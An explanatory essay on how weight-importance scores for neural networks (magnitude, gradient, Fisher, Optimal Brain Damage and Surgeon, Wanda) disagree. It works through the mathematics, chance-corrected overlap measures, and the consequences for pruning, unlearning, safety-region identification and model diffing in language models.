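# Disagreement among weight-importance measures, and what it means for claims about unlearning, safety and model changes

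## Weight-importance scores and the claims that rest on them

A weight-importance score estimates how much each weight in a neural network matters to some behaviour of the network. Engineers developed these scores in the late 1980s to decide which parts of a network they could delete. Researchers now also use them to remove specific knowledge from a language model, find the weights behind its refusal of harmful requests, and work out what a round of training changed. These newer uses all assume that the score selects the right weights. That assumption needs checking because different scores can rank the same weights very differently.

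### Basic terms

A neural network turns an input, such as text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. A large language model has billions of them. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the sum. Neurons that take the same inputs make up a layer, and each layer feeds the next. Programmers store the weights between two layers as a matrix, a table in which each neuron's weights fill a row or a column. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, "layer" means a larger block made up of an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of ordinary neurons.

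The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes slightly. If the gradient for a weight is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Training moves the weights in many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, so it may not accurately predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, which can be a large change.

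Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Companies use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. A mask marks every weight yes or no. Typically the top-scoring fraction, say 1%, gets a yes, and the experimenter then deletes those weights, freezes them during later training, or trains only them.

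### From pruning to claims about location

Pruning means deleting the parts of a network that contribute least. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined a neuron's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They explained that large weights are a poor guide to relevance because the effects of several may cancel, the neurons downstream may already be near their maximum, or the neuron itself may give nearly the same output whatever the input. A year later, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the same idea to single weights, defining a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective that deleting it causes. Testing the deletion of each neuron or weight separately would have taken far too long, so both groups used derivatives to estimate the effect. Most later scores also estimate the effect of deletion, with different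 shortcuts.

Engineers can quickly detect a bad score in pruning. They delete the low-scoring weights and test whether the smaller network still recognizes handwritten digits, for example. If it does, the selection was good enough, even if another would have worked as well. Pruning doesn't require anyone to believe that the remaining weights are where the network stores its knowledge of digits, but the later uses of these scores do require a belief of that sort.

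Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch, for instance when a person asks a company to erase their records. The data to remove form the forget set, and the data on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) began from a simple pruning rule and the Fisher score, which earlier work had used both for pruning and for protecting old skills while a network learns new ones. Their method shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. It rests on their stated intuition that some weights are probably important for the forget set and unimportant for the retain set. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) likewise treat pruning as a way to map which weights matter,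 and direct unlearning at "specific model weights rather than the entire model". For language models, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *WAGLE* that pruning scores are not enough, because they measure only a weight's value to general performance and ignore its role in what the model should forget. Their own score accounts for both, and they present it as a way to pinpoint the influential weights.

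Localized unlearning methods select the weights that supposedly hold the target knowledge and change only those. This approach rests on the assumption that the knowledge is stored in a limited set of weights and that high importance scores identify the weights in it. If the knowledge is also stored elsewhere, the model may stop producing the information while still containing it.

Safety research has borrowed pruning scores even more directly. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) computed two of these scores on harmful requests paired with refusals and again on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high only for the refusals. They concluded that the regions critical to safety make up about 3% of the weights. (They use "neuron" for a single entry of a weight matrix, where most authors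 mean a whole row or column.) A safety region is a set of weights, neurons or layers identified in this way as critical to safety. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a new score to decide which weights to train. If a model has weak safeguards, they train only the top-scoring weights on safe examples. If its safeguards are good, they freeze those weights and train the others on new tasks. Freezing protects the model only if changes to the other weights cannot undo its safety. Both papers assume that the region is a property of the model rather than a by-product of the particular prompts used.

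Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed inside it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that developers keep releasing refined versions of earlier models, and that it is often unclear exactly what changed. In model diffing, the size of a change can serve as its importance score. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones and extract the main directions of the difference, which they claim correspond to the model's new behaviours. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compare the two versions' internal activity instead of their weights, and report that they isolate directions "causally responsible" for the fine-tuned behaviours. Claims like these assume that the most prominent difference produces the new behaviour, which is not obvious. *Understanding AI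 from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists attributing a feature found in a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning as an open difficulty.

### Three ways for the claims to fail

Two scores may select different weights for the same behaviour on the same data. According to *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026), one common mismatch arises because a score based on size can rank a large but inactive weight highly, while a score based on gradients can pick out a weight too small to have much effect. If each score's user claims to have found the only place where the behaviour resides, at most one of them is right.

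The disagreement is less damaging if several sets of weights can each support the behaviour. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) distinguishes two tests. Reversion undoes a selected part of the fine-tuning and measures how much performance falls; retention keeps only the selected part and measures how much of the improvement remains. In one of the paper's image models, undoing a group of attention updates did not reduce accuracy, although keeping only that group preserved most of the improvement. Showing that weights are sufficient therefore does not show that they are necessary, and two scores that disagree may each identify a sufficient set. It can also be hard to establish which diffing method did better. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the inventors of two such methods tested them on different kinds of model with different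 measures, so their results cannot be compared.

A single score may also select different weights when the data change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, argue that a real safety region should be the same whichever set of harmful requests is used to find it, even if one set concerns fraud and another violence. They call this property convergent identifiability. Earlier work had mostly checked instead whether changing the region changes the model's safety and whether its other abilities survive. Refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with violence may use different weights. If so, a region found with one set is a region for that kind of request rather than "the safety region", and freezing it would protect less.

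Finally, several scores may agree with each other on every dataset and still select the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) explains why agreement is not enough. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an unlearning method changed the weights that store a phone number, and uses a second score to decide which weights those are. A match shows that the method and the score agree, but not that either is correct, because the researcher has no independent reference. Two scores that start from the same gradients might well match for that reason alone.

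An independent check on the scores needs evidence from outside them. One such check is the random-mask control, which repeats the whole procedure on a random selection of weights of the same size. If the outcome is the same, the choice of weights made no difference. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports this result for the SalUn mask. Le Cun and colleagues used the same idea long ago when they compared their deletions with random ones. However, a mask can beat a random one and still miss most of the weights that matter. In a stricter check, experimenters let only certain weights learn a piece of information, then count how many of those weights a method finds. Scores can also be tested on very small networks, where one can tell which weights are superfluous. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network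 Pruning*, compared three scores on a network that computes "exclusive or" (one input or the other, but not both), and only their own deleted the correct weights every time.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two masks is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of weights that appear in both masks by the number that appear in at least one. If two scores each select their top 100 weights and 40 weights appear in both masks, then 60 appear only in the first and 60 only in the second. That makes 160 weights in total, so the Jaccard index is 40/160, or 0.25.

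When two masks of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of weights they share. If that fraction is s, the index is s/(2 − s). These two masks share 40% of their weights, so their index is 0.25. An index of 0.5 would mean that they share two thirds.

Some overlap arises by luck. Suppose each of two masks is a random selection of a fraction r of the weights. A given weight lands in both with probability r². It misses both with probability (1 − r)², so it lands in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)², which is 2r − r². Dividing the first probability by the last gives the chance overlap:

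r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r)

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005 when each mask contains 1% of the weights, 0.053 at 10%, and 0.333 at 50%. Strictly, each value is a ratio of two averages, but with millions of weights the actual chance overlap is very close to it. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore strong agreement between two 1% masks but slightly below chance between two 50% masks. Ecologists face the same problem when they test whether two species occur together more often than chance would predict, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* also uses independence as the baseline.

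Some researchers compare more than two masks at once. Li and colleagues identify a region from each of ten datasets and divide the number of weights in all ten regions by the number in any of them. For n random masks, a weight lands in all of them with probability rⁿ and misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance overlap becomes:

rⁿ / (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

For random masks of 50% each, the expected overlap is about 0.001 with ten masks, against 0.333 with two. But a ten-way overlap can also be low when the score works quite well. Each further mask can only remove weights from the shared set and add weights to the union, so the ten-way figure can never exceed the lowest figure for any pair among the ten. Suppose that exactly 100 weights matter, and that on each dataset a score selects each of them independently with probability 90% and selects nothing else. Two masks then share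 about 81 weights out of 99, an overlap of 0.82, while ten masks share about 35 out of 100, an overlap of 0.35. The score is equally reliable in both cases, so a reader who took the 0.35 for a pairwise figure would greatly underestimate its reliability.

To compare overlaps between masks of different sizes, one can subtract the chance level J₀ from the measured overlap J and rescale:

(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

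The result is 1 when two masks are identical, 0 when they agree as much as random masks would, and negative when they agree less than that. The last column below shows the corrected value for a measured overlap of 0.40.

| Fraction of weights selected | Chance overlap, two masks | Chance overlap, ten masks | Two-mask overlap of 0.40 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.40 |
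| 10% | 0.053 | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

The correction can overstate agreement because it assumes that a random mask spreads evenly over the whole network. Suppose two scores each select 10% of the weights, all from the same half of the layers. Each mask then covers 20% of that half. Even if the choices within it are random, the expected overlap is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, about twice the 0.053 that the formula gives for 10%. The corrected value would be above zero even though the scores agree only on which layers to use. Wei and colleagues avoid this by taking the same fraction from every row of a matrix. Liao and colleagues draw random comparison sets with the same number of weights in each layer as the set under test.

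## Why the scores rank weights differently

Most importance scores estimate how much the loss would change if one weight were set to zero, but each leaves out a different part of the calculation. Two scores can therefore rank the same weights in opposite orders even when both are computed correctly.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Let w be a weight's value and g its gradient. The curvature h is the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight moves. If the weight moves by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about gδ + ½hδ². These are the first two terms of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Deleting the weight moves it from w to 0, so δ is −w:

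change in loss ≈ −gw + ½hw²

The simplest estimate keeps only the first term and ignores its sign, which gives |gw|, the absolute value of weight times gradient. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives this score by multiplying each weight by a switch c, which is 1 for a weight in use and 0 for a deleted one. By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate of gw as c starts to move away from 1. SNIP therefore estimates the effect of removing a weight from the effect of shrinking it very slightly. Lee and colleagues designed the score for pruning a network before training, but the formula also applies to trained models. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) uses it on Llama language models.

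The gradient measures the effect of adding a small fixed amount to a weight, while weight times gradient measures the effect of changing the weight by a small percentage. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* proves that this product equals the gradient with respect to the logarithm of the weight's absolute value.

Optimal Brain Damage keeps the second term instead. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the effects of separate deletions add up, and that terms beyond the second are negligible. At that minimum the average gradient is zero, so the first term vanishes and the score is ½hw². SNIP uses only the first term, so at a perfect minimum it would give every weight a score of zero on the training data. Before training, or on data unlike the training data, the gradients can be large and the first term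 may matter more.

Optimal Brain Surgeon drops the assumption that deletions add up. Hassibi and Stork used the full Hessian matrix H, which has an entry for every pair of weights giving the effect of a change in one on the gradient of the other. When they delete weight q, they also adjust all the remaining weights to limit the damage. The score is the increase in loss that remains after this adjustment:

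w² / (2[H⁻¹]qq)

Here [H⁻¹]qq is the diagonal entry for weight q in the inverse of H. If every off-diagonal entry of H is zero, the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage. If all the curvatures are also equal, the ranking is the same as ranking by magnitude. Hassibi and Stork found neither condition true in any problem they examined. In one "exclusive or" network with nine weights, magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and the full formula each deleted a different weight, and no amount of retraining brought the error back to zero after the first two methods' deletions. The full formula is hard to apply to large models because H has an entry for every pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues' network had about 2,600 weights, so H had 6.5 million entries, and a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸.

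### Scores with other starting points

Magnitude, |w|, measures only how large a weight is. It takes little compute because it uses no data, but for the same reason it ranks a model's weights the same way whether the researcher is studying refusals or arithmetic.

The plain gradient score, the size of the average gradient, measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in a weight. It doesn't account for how far the weight is from zero, so it can pick out weights too small to matter.

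The diagonal Fisher score is the average over examples of g². Researchers often use it as a substitute for curvature that takes less compute. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018) shows that the two are equal when the model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the data. Otherwise they differ by an extra term. Strictly, the Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, but most code uses the actual labels, which gives the empirical Fisher. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that the empirical Fisher need not capture curvature at all.

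The curvature of the loss and the squared gradient can differ widely even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model gives the answer "yes" a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the correct answer is yes. The curvature is p(1 − p), and the squared gradient is (1 − p)². If the model is badly wrong, with p = 0.01, the curvature is 0.0099 and the squared gradient is 0.98, about a hundred times larger. If it is confidently right, with p = 0.99, the curvature is the same but the squared gradient is only 0.0001. Examples where the model gives the correct answer a low probability can therefore dominate an empirical Fisher score.

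The name "Fisher" also covers two rankings. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), the Fisher pruning score is half the diagonal Fisher times the weight squared, which is Optimal Brain Damage with the Fisher in place of the curvature. Other researchers rank by the diagonal Fisher alone. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on four combinations of a small network and an image dataset, with no retraining after pruning. The Fisher alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four and about as well in the other. The best scores multiplied the weight's size by the square root of the Fisher, which gives the same order as the Fisher pruning score. With half the weights deleted from a small transformer trained on photographs, the Fisher alone preserved 29% of the original accuracy, while every version of the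 product preserved more than 94%. Berman and colleagues conclude that magnitude and Fisher are "not rivals but fragments" of one measure, in which magnitude gives the distance to zero and the Fisher gives the sensitivity along the way.

Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the size of the input it receives. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, motivate it with a neuron that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Even if w₁ is the smaller weight, deleting it does more damage to the output when x₁ is much larger than x₂. Large language models have a few inputs about a hundred times larger than the rest, so magnitude alone can be badly misleading there. For a weight that reads input j, the score is

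|w| · ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over the sample data. Squaring the score gives exactly the total squared change in the neuron's output when that one weight disappears. Sun and colleagues describe this as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron's own output instead of to the loss. After they deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven tasks was 54.2% with Wanda and 46.9% with magnitude, against 60.0% for the intact model.

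Wanda does not measure whether the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. A small change in an output can affect the model's predictions more than a large one. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from the last step of a language model, where a matrix turns the final internal state into a score for each possible next word. Changing the state along the directions that this matrix amplifies least moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did. But on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because those directions help separate the few most likely words.

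Integrated gradients addresses a different weakness, which is that a score may rely on a single point. The method moves a weight from zero to its actual value, w, in small steps, averages the gradient along the path, and multiplies the average by w. Suppose a model's output equals w up to w = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. At w = 3 the gradient and the curvature are both zero, so every score based on them is zero, although deleting the weight would lower the output from 1 to 0. Along the path the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 afterwards. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct answer of 1. When only one weight moves, the result equals the effect of deleting it. Computing this separately for every weight is as impractical as deleting each one, so in practice many parts of the model move together along one path. The scores then divide up the total change in output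 between the two ends of the path.

A learned mask selects a whole set of weights at once. The experimenter attaches an adjustable switch to every weight and trains the switches, usually with a penalty for each one left on, until the network shows the desired behaviour with few weights in use. The selected weights are sufficient together, but the individual switches do not estimate what each weight contributes alone.

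### Four weights, four different winners

The scores can disagree with only four weights and two data points. In the following table, the two gradients are for the first and second data points.

| Weight | Value | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 and −0.9 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Each of the first four scores below puts a different weight first.

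| Score | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | A, D, B, C |
| Mean gradient (size) | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | B, D, A, C |
| Diagonal Fisher | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.04 | C, B, D, A |
| Weight times mean gradient (size) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.2 | D, B, A, C |
| Half the Fisher times weight squared | 0.00045 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | 0.02 | D, C, B, A |

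A is large, but changing it barely affects the loss. B is already close to zero, but the loss is very sensitive to it. D is moderate in both size and sensitivity, so it ranks highest whenever the score multiplies the two. Deleting C would lower the loss by about 0.045 on one data point and raise it by about 0.045 on the other, so the average loss would barely change even though both predictions would. Whether C matters depends on whether one cares about average performance or individual examples.

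### When gradient and Fisher scores agree

The case of C follows from a general identity. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applied to a weight's gradients, this gives:

diagonal Fisher = (mean gradient)² + variance of the gradient

A, B and D have the same gradient on both data points, so their variance is zero and their Fisher score equals the squared mean. For C, the mean is zero, so the whole score of 0.81 is variance. The two scores rank weights identically if the variance is zero for every weight, or the same multiple of the squared mean for every weight. The rankings differ when some weights have consistent gradients and others have gradients that conflict between examples.

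The scores are therefore guaranteed to agree on a single example, and are more likely to agree on a narrow set of examples that all push the weights in the same direction. They are least likely to agree on data that the model has already learned well. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, point out that average gradients tend to zero as training converges. The Fisher score then consists almost entirely of variance, and the mean-gradient score ranks weights by the small averages that remain.

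The Fisher score also depends on batch size, so two researchers who both report it can be ranking weights by different quantities. Programs often average the gradients over a batch of examples and then square the result, because this is faster than squaring each example's gradient. With batches of b independent examples, the variance term shrinks on average to 1/b of its size. If both data points in the table form one batch, C's Fisher score falls from 0.81 to 0, and the Fisher order becomes B, D, A, C, which matches the gradient order.

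### Rescaling a network without changing it

Some scores depend on arbitrary details of how a network is written down. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and the constant by 10 makes its output ten times larger. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this change, so the next layer receives the same values as before and the network computes the same function.

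Many current language models have gated MLP layers, which multiply the outputs of two branches, one nonlinear and one linear. The same rescaling is exact for the linear branch, because multiplying its incoming weights by 10 multiplies the product by 10.

After the rescaling, the incoming weights are ten times larger. Their gradients are ten times smaller, because adding 0.001 to a weight is now a smaller relative change. The outgoing weights are ten times smaller and their gradients ten times larger. Weight times gradient stays the same for all of them, but magnitude and gradient scores change by a factor of 10, and Fisher scores by a factor of 100.

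Suppose D is one of the incoming weights of such a unit and A is one of its outgoing weights. After the rescaling, D is 10 with gradients of 0.02, and A is 0.3 with gradients of 0.1. D now ranks first by magnitude, and A now ranks above D by mean gradient and by Fisher. The order by weight times gradient is still D, B, A, C.

Optimal Brain Damage is also unaffected by the rescaling in principle, because the squared weight rises by a factor of 100 and the curvature falls by the same factor. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proves this, and also shows that a common method of estimating the curvature with random numbers does not preserve this invariance. Wanda is only partly affected. An outgoing weight keeps the same score because the smaller weight and the larger input cancel. The scores of all the incoming weights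 rise tenfold, which affects rankings across the layer but not within that neuron.

In experiments, rescaling can greatly change which neurons a score selects and how accurate a pruned network is. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100, then selected neurons by how much their activity varies. The selections from functionally identical networks overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.35, about the level expected by chance. A score that also accounts for the outgoing weights selected the same neurons every time, with an index of 1.0. The rescaling-invariant study tested magnitude pruning on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using factors of 1, 128 and 4,096. With 80% of the weights pruned and the network retrained, accuracy was 66.5% without rescaling and 15.8% with it. With 40% pruned, the figures were 68.8% and 63.1%.

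This kind of rescaling doesn't happen by accident, however. On the ordinary trained ResNet-18, magnitude did as well as the study's own rescaling-invariant score, which reached 66.0% with 80% of the weights pruned. Ordinary training seems to leave weights on similar enough scales for magnitude to be useful in pruning. Rescaling is a stronger objection to claims about where a behaviour resides, because a score that selects different weights in two networks that behave identically on every input cannot be measuring only their behaviour.

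### Choices that change the selection under a single score

Even researchers who use the same formula can end up with different masks, most obviously because they use different data. With only the first data point in the example, C would have a mean gradient of 0.9 and rank first, but with both points it ranks last. Real samples are larger, but often not by much. Lee and colleagues computed their scores from a single batch of 100 or 128 images, Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of text, and Salim and colleagues pruned with 32 examples from each dataset.

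The ranking also depends on which weights are compared with each other. Suppose A and D are in one layer, and B and C in another. The two largest weights in the whole network are A and D, but the largest in each layer are A and B. Sun and colleagues compare weights only within each neuron. When pruning language models, they found this consistently better than comparing across a layer, even with magnitude as the score. They did not see the same advantage in image classifiers.

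The cut-off can create or hide disagreement. In the example, mean gradient and weight times gradient have no overlap if each selects one weight, but they select the same pair, B and D, if each selects two. Salim and colleagues scored attention heads and MLP neurons before and after pruning, and found that those near the top and bottom of the ranking mostly kept their places while those in the middle moved the most. So a mask with its cut-off in the middle of the ranking is more likely to change after the model is modified.

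Molchanov and colleagues describe two ways to score a whole neuron by combining the scores of its weights. Both multiply each weight by its gradient. The first method adds up these products and squares the total, while the second squares each product and then adds the squares. If a neuron has two weights whose products are 0.2 and −0.2, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 0.08. Molchanov and colleagues found that the first method correlated very poorly with the measured effect of removing a neuron when the neuron had many weights.

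The rankings also depend on whether one averages the gradients over examples before or after taking absolute values. The table averages first, as do Lee and colleagues. If one takes absolute values first, C's gradients no longer cancel, so its gradient score becomes 0.9, the highest of the four, and its weight-times-gradient score becomes 0.045, the second highest. A paper that reports only "weight times gradient" therefore hasn't fully specified its ranking.

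### Redundancy and interaction

Most of the scores above treat each weight as if the others will stay as they are. The exceptions are Optimal Brain Surgeon, learned masks, and integrated gradients when many parts move along one path. Unlearning and pruning change many weights at once. When two weights, i and j, disappear together, the Taylor expansion contains the separate terms for each plus one more:

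hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

This term belongs to the pair, and no score computed for one weight at a time includes it.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 5 and −5 on the same input, which is always 1, and its correct output is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 12.5, so both look important. Deleting both leaves the loss unchanged, because the pair term of −25 cancels the two separate terms, which add up to 25.

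The opposite case causes more trouble for claims about stored knowledge. Imagine two neurons that each send a signal of 1 to a third, which is fully active once its total input reaches 1. Deleting either connection alone has no effect, so each scores zero even if the experimenter measures the effect exactly. Deleting both turns the third neuron off. If a model stores a fact in two places this way, a score can rate both copies as unimportant, and an unlearning method that relies on that score may leave both untouched.

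Real networks have such interactions. Le Cun and colleagues compared the total score of the weights they had deleted with the actual rise in loss. The total predicted the rise well until they had removed about 30% of the weights, after which it was too low, partly because the pair terms had grown. Salim and colleagues found that the correlation between the rankings before and after pruning was 0.95 to 0.98 when they removed 10% of the model, but 0.69 to 0.77 when they removed 50%.

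Recomputing the scores after each round of deletions improves pruning. On a small transformer trained on handwritten digits, it raised Berman and colleagues' summary measure of performance over the whole range of pruning from 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that deletions did no harm. However, this works only for step-by-step pruning, since a researcher who selects a mask once and then edits every weight in it can't update the scores along the way.

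Learned masks account for interactions because all the switches train together, but redundancy causes a different problem for them. If either of two copies is enough, the penalty on switches pushes the mask to keep only one, and which one it keeps may depend on chance. Two training runs can then produce masks that barely overlap, even though both contain weights that support the behaviour.

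## Pruning and fine-tuning language models

Four studies from 2026 apply more than one importance score to current language models. In some of their experiments, whether a pruned model still works, or whether a model learns anything in training, depends on which score is used. But a score can work well for pruning or fine-tuning without showing where the model stores its knowledge.

### Deleting a few thousand weights

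*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* reports the largest effects from the smallest selections of weights. The researchers scored every weight in the attention and MLP matrices of three models by weight times gradient, then set those with the most extreme scores to zero. They tested the resulting models on programming problems, HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in every two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Zeroing the same number of weights picked by size alone or by gradient alone caused no consistent collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B with 4,000 weights zeroed by weight times gradient repeated a comment over and over instead of writing a program. The versions with weights zeroed by size or by gradient all still wrote a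 correct program.

The paper's score is the classical first-order score used in SNIP and other pruning methods, under a new name. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that earlier work treated the product of weight and gradient only as a step towards pruning.

Their version, −gw, keeps the sign, so deleting the weights with the highest scores should raise the loss, and deleting those with the most negative scores should lower it. Both deletions ruined the models. The score identified weights that the models needed, but the predicted change in loss had the wrong sign for the negative ones. This isn't very surprising, since the score is reliable only for small changes and ignores the pair terms.

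According to the paper, selecting by size or by gradient misses many of these weights. The difference in damage makes that plausible, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many weights the selections share. Two random selections of 1,500 weights from three billion would share even one weight less than once in a thousand tries, so almost any overlap would have indicated agreement between the measures.

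Most of the selected weights were in the final layer, whatever the task. That suggests they help the model produce text in general and do not hold knowledge of programming or arithmetic. The average absolute score, however, was highest in the early and middle layers. Two researchers using the same score on the same model could therefore identify different parts of it as important, if one looked at the weights with the most extreme scores and the other looked at the average for each layer.

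The same paper also tests a less destructive use of the scores, with a random control. Quantization saves memory by rounding weights, here to 4 bits, and some methods keep the most important groups of weights at higher precision. On LLaMA3.2-3B, average accuracy on the programming tests was 29.2% when the researchers protected random groups, 29.7% when they protected the largest weights, 34.8% with a version of the Optimal Brain Surgeon score, and 35.2% with weight times gradient. On Gemma3-12B, the figures in the same order were 52.3%, 52.7%, 52.4% and 53.3%, so a random choice did almost as well as the best score, even though deleting a few thousand of the top-scoring weights had badly damaged the same model.

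### Removing experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in each layer with many smaller MLPs called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) removed half the experts from Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 24 layers of 60 experts and uses four per layer for each token.

They compared scores computed on the same 128 GSM8K problems. The activation score is the share of tokens the router sends to an expert. The router score is the average weight the router gives to the expert's output. The Fisher score combines the squared gradients of all the expert's weights.

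The overlap between the Fisher selection and each of the other two was a little under 0.3, which is below the 0.333 expected by chance when each selection keeps 30 of the 60 experts in a layer.

| Selections compared | Experts shared per layer, out of 30 | Jaccard index | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and activation | 13.3 | 0.285 | −0.07 |
| Fisher and router | 13.7 | 0.291 | −0.06 |
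| Activation and router | 21.5 | 0.549 | 0.32 |
| Two random selections | 15 | 0.333 | 0 |

The Fisher selection shared an average of 13.3 and 13.7 experts per layer with the other two, slightly fewer than a random selection would have. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because with 24 layers the average overlap between two random selections would fall between about 14.2 and 15.8 in 95% of cases. All three selections shared 8.8 experts per layer, more than the 7.5 expected from three random selections, but only because the activation and router selections overlap so much. A random selection would have included about 10.8 of the 21.5 experts that those two share.

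Activation and router scores agree, as expected, since both measure how much the router uses an expert. The below-chance overlap with Fisher is more surprising, because an expert that receives no tokens has a gradient of zero, so one would expect heavily used experts to score higher on Fisher too. Perhaps the model has already learned the tokens that its most heavily used experts handle, which would make their gradients small, but He and colleagues do not test this. They conclude that Fisher captures a different notion of an expert's usefulness, but they do not compare the overlaps with chance, a comparison that would have strengthened their case.

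The choice of score greatly affected how well the pruned model performed. The intact model solved 35.9% of GSM8K problems. With half the experts removed, it solved 18.0% using the Fisher score to select experts, 1.9% using either the activation or the router score, and 1.7% using the size of the experts' weights. Fisher was clearly the best of these scores for preserving mathematical ability, but the comparison did not test random selection on GSM8K. A random baseline would help because results can depend on which experts happen to be removed. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues removed experts at random, and average accuracy on eight common-sense tests was 9.1% with one random draw and 27.5% with another. On those tests, at least, a single run is not enough to tell whether a score is good or the selection was lucky.

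Removing neurons instead of whole experts helped about as much as changing the importance score. When they again used Fisher but deleted half the neurons in every expert, the model solved 35.0% of the GSM8K problems. Each expert apparently contains both useful and dispensable neurons, so removing whole experts also removes some useful neurons.

He and colleagues also checked how much the Fisher selection of neurons depends on the data. They selected half the neurons separately for each of eight tests. The selections for GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics test, shared 65.3% of their neurons, and those for two Chinese-language knowledge tests shared 69.6%. GSM8K and CMMLU, one of the Chinese tests, shared 53.8%, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. When converted to Jaccard indices and corrected for chance, the overlaps between different tests range from about 0.05 to 0.30. Changing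 the data can therefore alter the Fisher selection almost as much as changing the score altered the selection of experts.

Even so, 4.9% of the neurons were in all eight selections, about twelve times the share expected if the selections were random. Removing them brought accuracy on every test to about 5% or less. Another 4.0% were in none of the selections, and removing those left GSM8K accuracy at 31.2%. This is good evidence that the Fisher ranking separates neurons that accuracy depends on from neurons that can be removed with little loss. But neurons that matter for all eight tests are unlikely to be where the model stores its knowledge of any one subject.

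In the pruning comparison described earlier, Salim and colleagues found the same pattern of changes with weight times gradient and with Fisher. However, they compared each measure's ranking before pruning with its ranking afterward, and did not compare the two measures with each other. Two measures can both be stable in this sense and still select different neurons.

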